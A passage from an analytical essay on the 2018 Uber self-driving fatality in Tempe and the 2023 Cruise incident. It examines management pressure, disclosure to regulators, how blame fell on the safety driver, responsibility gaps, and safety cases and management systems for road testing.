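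Miller's report of damage nearly every other day in February would mean about a dozen cases that month, but the crashes and incidents in Uber's official records averaged about two a month. Miller may have counted minor scrapes that the records left out, or damage to cars that people were driving themselves, since the records cover only cars in autonomous mode. He mostly blamed Uber's drivers and technology, but in most of the recorded cases another vehicle hit Uber's car.

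Drivers did sometimes lose their jobs, since Uber dismissed nine for using their phones. Miller may have been thinking of other infractions, such as careless driving. The Information checked his claims with current and former employees, which gives the claims some weight, but a full list of the damage in February would be better evidence.

It is unclear what the recipients did in the five days before the crash. The only response Corbett describes came afterwards, when Uber discussed Miller's concerns in its internal safety review. In December 2018, the company told Fortune that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road" and committed to safety improvements. Miller had left Uber in March, the same month he sent the email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*.

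The organisation had only five days to respond to a criticism of its whole test programme. Retraining drivers or changing the safety culture would have taken months, but putting two people in each car could have been much quicker. Three of the ten Tempe teams were on shift at the time of the crash. If the teams were the same size, that was about 76 drivers for 40 cars, so managers could have parked a few cars and put two people in each of the rest.

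Some employees had raised safety concerns about one-person crews before the email, when Uber made the change in October 2017, according to Fortune's (2018) summary of a New York Times report. Executives who had heard those concerns had five months to reconsider before the crash, rather than the five days the email left them.

When an email goes to seven people, responsibility can become diffused because each can assume that another will reply. But Meyhofer ran the division and had the authority to act alone, so uncertainty over whose job it was would be a poor excuse for him. Miller had no safety department to write to and had to choose for himself who ought to know, which may explain why he wrote to so many people.

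### Mileage targets and the chief executive's visit

Uber's managers also had reasons to keep the cars moving. In March 2018, the division was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), a New York Times article based on about 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the operation. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

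The division was also preparing for a visit from Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, due in April according to 12News. He had considered closing the self-driving programme before deciding that Uber needed it. The Arizona team saw the visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without interventions, according to the New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

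A rough calculation shows how difficult that would have been. Suppose that the cars had met their target, that interventions came at random, and that the ride covered a distance equal to one lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe loop. Then

chance of a ride with no intervention = e^(−11.2/13) ≈ 0.42

where e is about 2.718. Even at the target rate, more than half of such rides would have needed a driver to step in, and the cars were falling short of the target.

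Such a target can also affect safety directly, because drivers can improve the figures by waiting longer before they take over. There is no evidence that Uber's supervisors told drivers to hold back, but a driver who took over whenever in doubt would have made the figures worse.

The 13-mile figure also complicates the idea that the driver became complacent because the car rarely failed, since it implies that drivers were intervening about once a lap. But many of those interventions may have been for problems that drivers could anticipate, such as the construction zones and tall vehicles Wakabayashi mentions. A driver who handled those well could still have come to trust the car on an open road at night.

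The investigators' documents contain less about pressure than the news reports do. The NTSB did not list schedule pressure among the crash's causes, and its operations report gives no mileage target. The report does list, among the drivers' duties, collecting data for the engineers and demonstrating that the technology was safe and reliable. Those duties are awkward to combine if a driver thinks the car is doing badly. The clearest sign of pressure is Uber's explanation for removing the second crew member. The company told investigators that the change let it run more test cars and that one person was enough because the tablet had become simpler.

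In November 2017, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars so that it could concentrate on development, even though this meant giving up a public showcase. But the division still had an ambitious deadline. *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday's fatal crash* reports that it had hoped to offer driverless rides to the public by the end of 2018, a goal that was already slipping.

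Managers probably wanted more miles and fewer interventions, as managers of any such programme would. Nobody has shown that a particular executive knowingly put these goals ahead of safety. But the company had no safety manager who could object on equal terms, so the people who wanted more miles faced little internal opposition.

In November 2018, Uber published its own safety report and a review it had commissioned from the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) quotes the reviewers' warning that a safety culture "is not something that springs up ready-made" after a near-disaster. They thought it grew slowly from practical measures, so they did not expect a new department alone to solve the problem.

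### What Cruise's employees knew

In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the NTSB, Sumwalt (2019) said that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers testing automated vehicles. Four years later, a crash in San Francisco exposed a failure in what employees of Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, told regulators afterwards.

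On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi that had no safety driver. The robotaxi hit her as well. By Cruise's account, the car classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She suffered serious injuries.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the press, interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Its January 2024 report found that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash to regulators the next day. Those colleagues learned of it "on the fly" while watching the video with state and federal officials, according to *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing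 report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (Axios, 2024).

CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision* reports instead that employees at several of the meetings knew about the dragging and played the video to explain what had happened. Both accounts could be right if they describe different meetings or different people at the same meeting.

The video did not play properly. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), Cruise also said that it had tried to send regulators the full 45 seconds but that only part went through, because of what the law firm's report called "internet connectivity issues". Employees who knew about the dragging could still have told the officials that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet.

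Diffusion of responsibility is easier to imagine at Cruise than at Uber. In Tempe, knowledge of the hazard was split across several departments, and somebody had to put it together. At Cruise, many people knew one simple fact that any of them could have passed on in a sentence. Each could have assumed that a colleague had already done so or that the video would make it obvious, but nobody made sure that the video did.

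People who want to protect their employer also have a reason to keep quiet, whether or not someone else might speak up. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reports that Cruise's executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators. According to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024), the law firm found no intentional deception and attributed much of the failure to poor leadership and a misunderstanding of what regulators expected.

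That finding deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation and was trying to settle with its California regulator when the report came out. A judge had ordered the company to attach the report to its settlement motion, according to a filing by Cruise (2024). Liedtke (2024) reported that the US Justice Department had also opened an inquiry. But the law firm severely criticised the executives, and the number of interviews makes the report a better source on who knew what than anything published about Uber's managers.

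Cruise accepted the criticism, called its actions "woefully short" of what was needed and apologised to the pedestrian, regulators, the press and the public, according to WardsAuto's *Cruise 'Misled' Frisco Robo-Taxi Accident Investigators*. It also admitted failing to update its statement to the press. Diffusion of responsibility is a weaker explanation for that failure. Axios reports that Cruise's leaders had seen the full video and were determined that journalists should know the robotaxi had not caused the initial collision, yet they did not correct the company's account to include the dragging.

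## Who was blamed after the Tempe crash, and whether rightly

Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes the remark to show how quickly attention turned to Vasquez. Five years after the crash, Vasquez became the only person convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death.

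### From settlement to plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, 12News reports. The NTSB had not yet published even its preliminary findings.

The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). On 4 March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor ruled out charges against the company, writing that after a thorough review of the evidence, her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019).

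Polk gave no other grounds. She did not discuss what Uber's managers knew, list the offences she had considered or mention any employee except the driver. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether she thought Uber had acted lawfully or only thought a prosecution would fail.

With Uber cleared, Maricopa no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk sent the driver's case back. She thought the video of the collision was probably inaccurate. She advised the police to have an expert work out what the driver would or should have seen.

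Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, according to CKOM, and she pleaded not guilty in September. Announcing the charge, County Attorney Allister Adel said that anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for controlling the vehicle safely, ABC15 reports. Adel treated Vasquez as an ordinary distracted driver, although Uber had hired her to supervise a car that drove itself.

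DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) gave February 2021 as the trial date, but the case was still open in June 2022, when the safety driver's lawyers demanded in a letter that the county drop it (Kratter and Morrison, *Demand For Dismissal*, 2022). On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports. The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

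Under Arizona law, negligent homicide means causing a death through a gross failure to notice a substantial risk. Endangerment means knowingly disregarding a substantial risk of imminent death or injury to someone else, whether or not anyone is hurt. By pleading guilty to endangerment, Vasquez admitted taking a risk with other people's safety. Her conviction does not legally establish that her inattention killed Herzberg, and no jury tested the evidence that it did.

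### What "probable cause" means

The investigators, the courts and the public were answering different questions, but several news reports treated the NTSB's finding about Vasquez as if it settled who was to blame. The board had called her failure to monitor the road the "probable cause" of the crash, but DW, reporting the charge, and Transport Topics, reporting the plea, called it the "main" cause and reported it alongside the prosecutors' decisions.

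| Process | Question | Result in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | What led to the crash, and what would prevent another? | Driver's inattention as probable cause; Uber's management, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's oversight as contributing factors |
| Criminal case | Did someone commit a defined offence, beyond reasonable doubt? | No charge against Uber; a guilty plea from the driver |
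| Civil claim | Who must pay for the loss? | A settlement, so no ruling |
| Moral judgement | Who acted wrongly, given what they knew and could do? | Open to argument |

The term "probable cause" can be confusing, because in criminal law it means enough evidence to justify a search or an arrest. The NTSB report uses it in both senses, giving the probable cause of the crash and recording that a police specialist found no probable cause to sample the driver's blood.

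A safety investigation also lacks the protections of a trial. The NTSB describes its investigations as having "no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Companies and agencies can join an investigation as parties, which lets them supply technical facts and propose findings. In the Tempe investigation, the parties were two Volvo companies, Uber's self-driving division and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Vasquez gave an interview but was not a party. Party status did not protect Uber or Arizona from the board's criticism, but the board's finding about Vasquez was not meant to serve as a verdict.

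The NTSB does not explain in its report why it treats one factor as the probable cause and another as only contributing. Green traces the distinction to Jerome Lederer, an early head of US air safety investigation, who treated the event closest to a crash as its probable cause and more remote ones as contributing factors. Elish cites Lederer for nearly the opposite view. In 1974, Lederer argued that calling a crash "pilot error" does not explain it, and that investigators should separate out errors induced by an aircraft's design.

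Green argues that if closeness in time is the test, the board applied it inconsistently. Herzberg's walk into the car's path and the ADS's failure to recognise her also came just before the collision. The board called her crossing a contributing factor but left the ADS's failure out of its statement of cause, though elsewhere in the report it criticised Uber for managing the software's limits badly.

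The board could defend putting the driver's failure in a category of its own by arguing that a system under test will make mistakes. Investigators might then reasonably look for the protection that should have stopped a mistake from killing someone, which on the night of the crash was the driver. But the same argument applies to the other protections that Uber had removed or restricted, including the second crew member and Volvo's automatic braking, so it does not justify separating the driver's failure from them.

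### The moral crumple zone

Elish's general explanation for why blame falls on people like Vasquez starts from a mismatch between control and responsibility. Engineers, managers and regulators decide in advance much of what an automated system will do, so the operator controls only part of it. The rules on responsibility have not kept up. US aviation law, for example, still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that software flies most of the way.

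The operator also has to take over at the hardest moments, as Bainbridge observed. Certification can hide the problem, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it hands over with the required notice. If the pilot then makes a mistake, the rules can treat only the pilot as having failed.

News coverage after an accident tends to focus on the operator, who ends up taking the blame for a failure that many people helped to produce, while the technology keeps its reputation. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish thinks this can happen without anyone intending it.

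Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but their control room didn't directly show a water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. News reports stressed the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had recognised the problem with the sensors and was beginning to replace them.

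Elish also describes a case in which the public blamed the machine. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its operators could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

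The Tempe crash met both conditions. Within days, the police released video of the driver looking down and then gasping. Elish wrote before prosecutors charged anyone, and their later decision to prosecute only the driver fits her prediction.

Other parts of the case fit less well. Her concept concerns people with limited control over a system. Vasquez could not change the software, but she could have put her phone away and braked at any time. The Air France pilots, by contrast, were trying to do their job when they made their mistakes. The crash also damaged the reputation of Uber's technology. The NTSB described its failures in detail, Arizona's governor banned Uber from testing there, and in 2020 the company sold its self-driving division, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*.

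An earlier incident in San Francisco is closer to what Elish had in mind. On 14 December 2016, a taxi's dashboard camera recorded one of Uber's test Volvos driving through a red light. Uber blamed human error and suspended the driver. In February 2017, the New York Times, citing two employees and internal documents, reported that the car had been driving itself. It also reported that Uber's mapping software had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area.

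Both explanations could be true, since a safety driver is supposed to brake if the car is about to run a red light. But if the newspaper was right, the software made the mistake and the driver failed to catch it, yet Uber publicly blamed the driver without mentioning the software. People crossing the street near those six lights needed to know about the software. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and no official investigation settled the matter, so the evidence is weaker than in Tempe, where investigators had the car's data and video of its driver.

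### The case for holding the driver responsible

Vasquez knew what her job required. She had completed Uber's training and later refresher classes, and the NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the automated driving system as a factor. Uber had clearly banned hand-held phones, though it rarely checked. Arizona law also forbids watching images on a display while driving. Nobody had asked her to watch the show, which streamed for the whole trip, and she could have switched it off at any time in those 39 or so minutes without any loss to herself.

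According to Transport Topics, the prosecutor said at the sentencing hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. In March 2018, however, drivers also had to record events on a tablet, and Uber did not limit the person in the driver's seat to watching and intervening until after the crash. But Vasquez had not needed to use the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, so the extra duty does not explain why she was looking down.

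Her lawyers instead told the court that she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was distracted by her work and deserves less blame than if she had been watching television. The streaming records cannot rule this out, because they prove only that the show was playing, not that she was watching it.

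The defence's account conflicts with her NTSB interview, in which she said that her own phone was in her purse, that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the tablet. The investigators concluded from the cabin video that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her own phone. The changing explanations make the defence's account harder to believe, though it was never tested at trial.

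Blaming her for the death, and not just for taking a risk, also assumes that watching the road would have prevented it. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to BusinessLIVE, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But Green argues that few drivers would have avoided Herzberg, given her dark clothing, the poor light and the unlikely place she chose to cross, and that long supervision of a reliable car slows drivers' reactions further. He concludes that looking away "had no effect on the outcome".

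Green may be right that the police and the board were too confident. Drivers who expect an obstacle respond faster than those who do not, and Polk also wanted better evidence of what a driver could have seen. But Green's conclusion goes too far, because a driver who brakes too late to prevent a collision can still make it less severe. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds and the average braking of 0.92 g that police measured at the site, a driver whose brakes took full effect one second before impact would have hit Herzberg at about 13 mph instead of 39. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive a collision at the lower speed. The safety driver therefore probably lost at least a chance to save her, even if an attentive person might not have avoided the crash.

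### Complacency and a deliberate choice

The NTSB described the driver's conduct in two ways that seem to conflict. It called a 26.5-second look at the console earlier in the trip "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". But it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which would make it a common human response to a reliable machine.

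Green thinks the board should have accepted the full implications of its second description. He argues that no one could concentrate through 73 circuits of the same monotonous road, so the safety driver's inattention resulted from the conditions Uber created. Blaming her for it is an example of what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain someone's behaviour by character and overlook the situation. He also cites Holden's 2009 review of 27 NTSB accident investigations, in 26 of which the board named a human as the cause. That proportion could reflect a bias, or people could really have made mistakes in most of those accidents.

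He finds "complacency" a circular explanation because investigators infer that a driver was complacent from the fact that she crashed, then use her complacency to explain the crash. As support, he cites a line ending "Automation complacency!", which he wrongly attributes to the NTSB's report. It comes from a separate statement by the board's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, who also criticised the driver for using a phone, which she knew was prohibited.

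Green's charge of circularity is unfair to the research on complacency. Parasuraman and his colleagues measured complacency in a flight simulation, without reference to any accident, so their general claim could have turned out false. The charge is stronger against calling the Tempe driver complacent, because the board had to infer her trust in the automation from where she looked, and many drivers use phones in cars that have no automation.

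The safety driver's decision to start the show and her later glances at the console need separate explanations. Trust built up over dozens of uneventful trips could explain why she felt safe looking down for several seconds at a time, and it could also have made the show seem harmless when she started it. But she started it before the car was on a public road, when she had nothing to monitor, so a lapse in attention can't excuse that decision.

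Deliberate behaviour can be predictable. Supermarkets, for example, expect a certain number of customers to steal, and the thieves still choose to do it. Complacency can partly explain the driver's choice without making it involuntary.

How much blame the safety driver deserves depends partly on why she wasn't watching the road. A driver who tries to watch but finds her mind wandering after an hour deserves very little, because people cannot sustain attention by willpower alone, whereas one who sets up a show to watch has made the task harder for herself. The safety driver also didn't need to judge the risk correctly, because Uber had already banned using the phone. Complacency is therefore a good excuse for slow reactions and a wandering gaze, but a poor one for streaming a show.

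### The case against stopping at the driver

Uber could not have known that Vasquez would stream a show on 18 March, but it had every reason to expect that some driver would do something similar. It had already caught 18 of them using phones. The difference between one driver and a fleet matters here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 cars are out on a given night with one person in each, and that any one driver has a 1 in 20 chance of being seriously distracted by a phone. Then

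chance that at least one driver is distracted = 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Each of the 30 drivers will probably behave well, but on about four nights in five at least one will not, so a manager who counts on all of them being attentive will usually be wrong. The Tempe driver's lawyer made the same argument in court, saying that with one person in the car, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen", according to Transport Topics. Landsberg also called the crash predictable except for its exact time and place.

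Uber also controlled how much harm a distracted driver could do to other people. It chose the speed and the route, put only one person in the car, suppressed emergency braking and left most of the cabin videos unwatched. Although the driver decided to look away, it was Uber that decided the car would barely brake while she did. She may not have known this, since the NTSB does not say whether her training covered the braking rules.

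Green compares the parties by how much time and knowledge each had to prevent the death. The driver had a few seconds, while Uber had months and large resources. He adds that Uber chose to test with an SUV, and cites studies in which such vehicles were 50 to 340 percent more likely than cars to kill a pedestrian they hit. He concedes that a smaller car might have killed Herzberg too.

This comparison is a good guide to prevention, because a company can remove a danger from every car, while a driver can only behave well in one. It is a less reliable guide to blame. By the same measure, Green counts Herzberg among the main causes of her own death, since she could have waited for the car to pass. That may be true, but the drugs in her blood may have impaired her judgement, and she endangered mainly herself, whereas Uber and its driver had each taken on a duty to protect other people from the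 car.

Uber's managers had five months to put a second person back in the car. The driver also had more than a few seconds to act, since she could have put her phone away at any point during the trip.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

People often discuss such cases as though there were a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming Uber more means blaming the driver less. Her lawyer reasoned partly this way when he told the judge that Uber should share some blame and asked for a lighter sentence.

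If a family's loss is worth $1 million, the compensation should add up to $1 million, so a court that makes one party pay more will usually make another pay less. Moral blame is not divided this way, because it depends on what each person did, knew and could have done. Suppose a mechanic leaves a wheel loose and an inspector signs off the car without looking at it. Each is fully to blame for a serious lapse, and discovering the inspector's lapse does not make the mechanic's less serious.

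The same test applies to Tempe. If an email surfaced in which an Uber manager admitted to having watched a video of Vasquez streaming shows and done nothing, the manager would deserve severe blame. But the email would not change Vasquez's own choice or what she knew when she made it.

Uber's misconduct can reduce the safety driver's blame, but only if it made her job harder to do properly. If supervisors had seen drivers using phones and let it pass, she could have believed that the ban was a formality. Removing the second crew member also made the job harder, because she then had to work alone and manage the tablet herself.

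On this view, the driver and Uber both deserve substantial blame. The driver is to blame mostly for using her phone, and much less for poorly monitoring a machine that few people could monitor well. Uber is to blame for relying on her while removing the means of catching her lapses. Her probation seems proportionate to her share. The worse failure of justice is that no public process examined any manager's conduct as carefully, though a court might not have convicted one.

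Treating blame as unlimited is also risky, because investigators could declare everybody fully responsible and change nothing. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly helps prevent that. The driver is responsible for streaming a show, and whoever approved one-person crews is responsible for doing so without a replacement safeguard.

### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

A jury or the public may treat blame as a fixed sum, even if it need not be one. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, final version 2020), Awad and his colleagues studied how people judge such crashes. They collected their first data set in September 2017, six months before the Tempe crash, from 786 US residents recruited online.

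Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and correct mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine, which gave four combinations. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly steered into another lane, killing a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, using separate 100-point scales, so they could give both drivers the maximum rating.

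In a study by Awad and his colleagues, when only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The second result applies directly to Tempe, where the ADS was the main driver, a human was watching and neither braked. The researchers feared that juries would underreact to faults in such cars, so they thought safety might need regulation as well as lawsuits.

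The experiment does not show that the participants were wrong, because someone could reasonably blame a machine less for being unable to understand what it has done and still blame the company that built it. The brief stories about invented crashes also leave out training, phone bans and unwatched cabin videos, which people argue about in the Tempe case. But if jurors judge the driver by her lapse and excuse the machine, a company gains some protection just by putting a person behind the wheel.

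Other studies suggest that the result depends on how much control people think the human has. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), which concerns fire service staff, summarises several. In one, people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed less able to control them, but still held humans partly responsible at high levels of automation. In another, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash if the vehicle was driving itself than if a person was driving. An analysis of social media comments found that people also blamed the publicity surrounding automated vehicles.

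These findings make word choice important in a case like Tempe. A prosecutor who calls the accused a "driver" and the offence "distracted driving" suggests that she controlled the car in the usual way. Calling her the supervisor of an experimental machine would direct attention to the people who designed the experiment. Both descriptions are accurate, but jurors might well assign blame differently depending on which one they heard.

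### Whether Tempe had a responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that with learning machines, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could foresee. If that behavior harms someone, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

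Uber's engineers knew that the ADS would make errors, though they could not have predicted that it would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within a few seconds. The company also taught its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Anyone who puts a machine on the road knowing that it will fail in unpredictable ways has good reason to add protections that work whatever the failure is. Matthias's argument is stronger for a finished product whose makers had good grounds to think it safe than for a prototype whose makers were looking for its faults.

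Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the responsibility gap is several problems. The table applies their four kinds of gap to the Tempe crash.

| Gap | What is missing | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | No clear gap: the driver broke a known rule, and managers removed safeguards against a foreseeable danger |
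| Moral accountability | People able to understand and explain what they did through the system | Small: investigators reconstructed the ADS's decisions and Uber explained its braking rules, but not every design choice |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their decisions to citizens | Partial: the public never learned why prosecutors cleared Uber, but no machine prevented them from explaining |
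| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Large: nobody had the written duty to compare the route's hazards with the limits of the software and the drivers |

The largest gap in responsibility existed before the crash and came from the way Uber organised its work, which gave no one the duty to check how the software and the drivers would fail together. Managers could have assigned that duty without understanding any more about how the software learned. The gap also limits what anyone can say about blame afterwards. An engineer who was never told to make this check has a better excuse than a manager who was responsible for the whole programme and never assigned it.

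The Tempe crash mostly involved duties that were never assigned to anyone or that people breached without being punished. The managers remain unnamed because of what investigators and prosecutors chose to publish, not because the software was too hard to understand.

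## Ways to give each safety duty to a named person

Before a test, a company can easily name the person who must deal with each hazard. But that person also needs the means to do the job, and somebody else has to check that they are doing it. At Uber, the means, the checks or both were often missing.

Two tools can help a company find such gaps. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough for a stated use. A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's standing arrangements for assigning, doing and checking safety work. If a safety case argues that a test is safe because the driver is alert, the SMS gives someone the job of checking that this remains true.

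### Three claims about a driver and a car

Koopman and Osyk propose that a safety case for road testing support three claims: the safety driver is alert and can respond to a failure in time, the driver handles failures adequately, and the ADS fails in ways that a person can supervise effectively. A company needs all three because even an alert driver is unlikely to prevent a crash if they steer the wrong way or have only half a second to act.

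A company could make a testable claim about driver attention, such as that its drivers look away from the road for more than two seconds at most once an hour. Video from a cabin camera could disprove that claim, whereas "our drivers pay attention" is too vague to test. The company would also need to measure response times. An instructor could trigger a harmless fault on a test track near the end of a two-hour drive, since a driver who responds quickly in the first ten minutes may be slower later. Operations staff can collect the video, but somebody outside operations should analyse it, because a bad result would take cars off the road.

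Attention does not guarantee a correct response, as Victor and colleagues found on a test track. To show that drivers handle failures well, trainers would have to stage many of them, preferably copying faults that engineers had already seen in the software. If drivers mishandle a share q of failures, the chance that they handle n staged failures without a mistake is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If drivers mishandle 1 in 100 failures, the chance that they handle n staged failures without a mistake drops below 5 percent only when n reaches 299. A company therefore needs about 300 staged failures without a mistake before it can be 95 percent confident that its drivers mishandle fewer than 1 in 100. Thirty drivers could face ten each, but the result would describe the group and not its weakest member. It would probably also overstate the drivers' ability, because people on a test track expect something to happen.

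The claim about the ADS is easy to overlook. Engineers try to make failures rare, but a safety driver also needs them to be noticeable. Consider a driver who waits to see whether the car will slow for a pedestrian. The time between the moment when the car should have started slowing and the last moment when the driver can still stop is

u/(2a) − u/(2b)

where u is the car's speed, a is its normal deceleration for a pedestrian and b is the hardest braking available to the driver. Take a speed of 44 mph and the 0.92 g of braking that police measured in Tempe. If the car normally slows at a gentle 3 m/s², the driver has about 2.2 seconds to notice that it hasn't started and to brake. If it normally brakes at 6 m/s², the driver has about half a second, which is less than most people need. A software update that made the car brake later and harder could therefore make testing more dangerous even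 if the car missed no more pedestrians than before.

To support this claim, engineers would have to list the kinds of failure they expect, how often each occurs and how much warning it gives. Trainers would supply the drivers' response times. Someone with access to both would then compare them, a duty nobody at Uber had. The comparison also needs repeating as the software changes, since a driver's task can get harder as the ADS improves, as Koopman and Osyk argue.

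### The four parts of a safety management system

US aviation regulators promote a safety management system (SMS) with four parts: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. The NTSB says other transport industries have adopted it.

A company's safety policy sets out who makes each safety decision. For example, the company might have a safety manager outside operations decide on new routes, with a named deputy for nights and holidays.

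Under safety risk management, that manager looks for hazards and chooses protections. For example, someone might count the people who cross a street outside the crosswalks after a concert. If the software cannot predict their paths, the manager might limit the cars to 25 mph there or keep them off the street until the software can.

Safety assurance means finding out whether the protections work. A month later, an analyst compares the number of times drivers braked for pedestrians with the number the company expected, and checks whether supervisors reviewed the required amount of cabin video.

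Safety promotion covers training and communication. Before their next shift, drivers learn which pedestrians the software cannot predict and why the speed limit has changed. They also hear about any near misses on the route, including those that involved a colleague's mistake.

Risk management and assurance are easy to confuse. Uber managed a risk when it fitted cabin cameras, but it needed assurance to discover that hardly anyone watched the recordings. The NTSB found weaknesses in all four parts of the company's safety management.

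### How Uber reorganised

After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department and hired someone with long experience in safety management to lead it. It moved the training and operational safety teams from operations into the new department, which made them independent of the people developing and testing the ADS. An aviation safety specialist took over operational safety. According to the NTSB, the purpose was to create checks and balances.

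Uber also divided the work in each car between two safety drivers, whom it renamed "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in an emergency. The one in the passenger seat recorded events on the tablet and also kept watch. Recruits had at least 30 hours of instruction and assessment, including practice in communicating with each other, before they operated a test car.

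Before the crash, Uber let employees drive for up to ten hours, with a compulsory break after four and a half. Afterwards, it allowed four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. This should reduce fatigue, but two hours is still long for a task in which people usually get worse at detecting rare signals within about half an hour. Two trained people in a car could swap seats more often than every two hours, but the NTSB does not mention whether Uber's crews did.

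A new "concern reporting" channel let any employee raise a safety issue and ask for testing to stop. Robbie Miller, who emailed executives a warning five days before the crash, had no such channel. But asking for a stop is weaker than being able to order one, so the channel's effectiveness depends largely on who has to answer and how soon. A company could strengthen it by suspending the tests in question until a named person replies.

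Uber expected to complete its safety management system (SMS) in four or five years, by 2024. The NTSB concluded that the plan and the closer oversight of drivers began to address the problems behind the crash, and it recommended that Uber finish implementing the SMS. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

### Cameras that watch the driver

The NTSB called live monitoring of drivers a crucial change. Uber fitted its cars with a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away from the road for several seconds. At the same time, the system sends a report to the driver's supervisor, who reviews the video and decides whether to act.

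The exact number of seconds matters, so the next table applies four possible settings to the safety driver's last glance in Tempe, which began about six seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. To stop before reaching her, the car had to be braking fully by about 1.2 seconds before impact.

| Chime sounds after looking away for | Time before impact | Time left to look up and brake fully |
|---|---|---|
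| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | None |

If the driver needed 1.5 seconds to react, a chime after two or three seconds could have prevented the collision. A chime after four seconds would probably only have made it less severe, and by five seconds she was already looking up.

The driver looked at the console for 26.5 seconds, 23.5 minutes before the crash. If a supervisor had read a report of this straight away, they could have called the car back to base. That would have required someone on every shift to read reports as they arrived, rather than the next morning.

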